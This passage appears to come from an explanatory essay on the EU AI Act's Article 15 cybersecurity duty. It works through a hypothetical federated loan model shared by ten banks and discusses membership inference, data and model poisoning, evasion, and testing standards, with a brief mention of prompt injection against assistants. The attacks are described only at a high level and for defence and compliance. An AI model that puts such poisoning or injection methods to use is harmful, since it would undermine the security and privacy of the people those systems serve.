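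The outsider might use membership inference, which tests whether someone's record was in the training data. If it worked, it would reveal that the person had borrowed from one of the ten banks. Cryptographic methods can hide each bank's update from the server, which protects customers during training but doesn't stop this attack on the finished model. Hiding the updates also makes it harder for the server to compare them and find a false one. The bank may therefore have to accept more risk of one attack to reduce the risk of another, and it should record the reasons for its choice.

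The Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. For this model, it could include:

| Attack | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Records of where each bank's data came from, and the model's errors after testers falsify repayment records at one bank |
| Model poisoning | The source and hash of any pre-trained component, and results with false updates tailored to the aggregation rule |
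| Evasion | The share of rightly refused applications that testers got approved, with the changes they were allowed to make |
| Confidentiality attacks | How often testers could tell whether a known customer was in the training data |

The bank could also use a checklist such as *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. Its yes-or-no questions cover whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether robustness test reports exist. A bank could truthfully answer yes to the second question whether it ran one weak attack or hired experts for a month.

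### What "appropriate" can mean

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, although nobody has a general defence against several of the attacks it names. One could object that this duty is either impossible to meet or so vague that any paperwork will satisfy it. Lawmakers could not have solved this by setting a numerical threshold, because even the best robust accuracy reported for image classifiers covers only one narrow kind of attack on small images and reveals almost nothing about the robustness of systems that assess loans.

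One could reasonably reply that the law regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Article 15 requires security measures to suit the circumstances and risks, and it lists detection and response alongside prevention. Even if a bank can't make its model robust, regulators can demand controls that already exist, such as having employees check large loans, limiting how much the system may lend in a day and keeping an earlier version of the model to restore. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest designing assistants on the assumption that prompt injection is possible, as CaMeL's designers did.

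Documented testing is a less reliable safeguard, because most of the broken defences described earlier also had documented tests. Its value will depend on the missing standards. A useful standard would require the provider to state a threat model, give testers full knowledge of the defence, include testers who did not build it, and report how often their attacks succeeded. Such testing would cost more than completing a checklist, though AI agents are making the routine part cheaper.

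Instructions on how to test would stay useful for longer than a list of particular attacks. The standards bodies' work was already more than a year late in July 2026, and attackers need far less time than that to change their methods. The standards bodies may still be tempted to list attacks, because a list is easier to audit.
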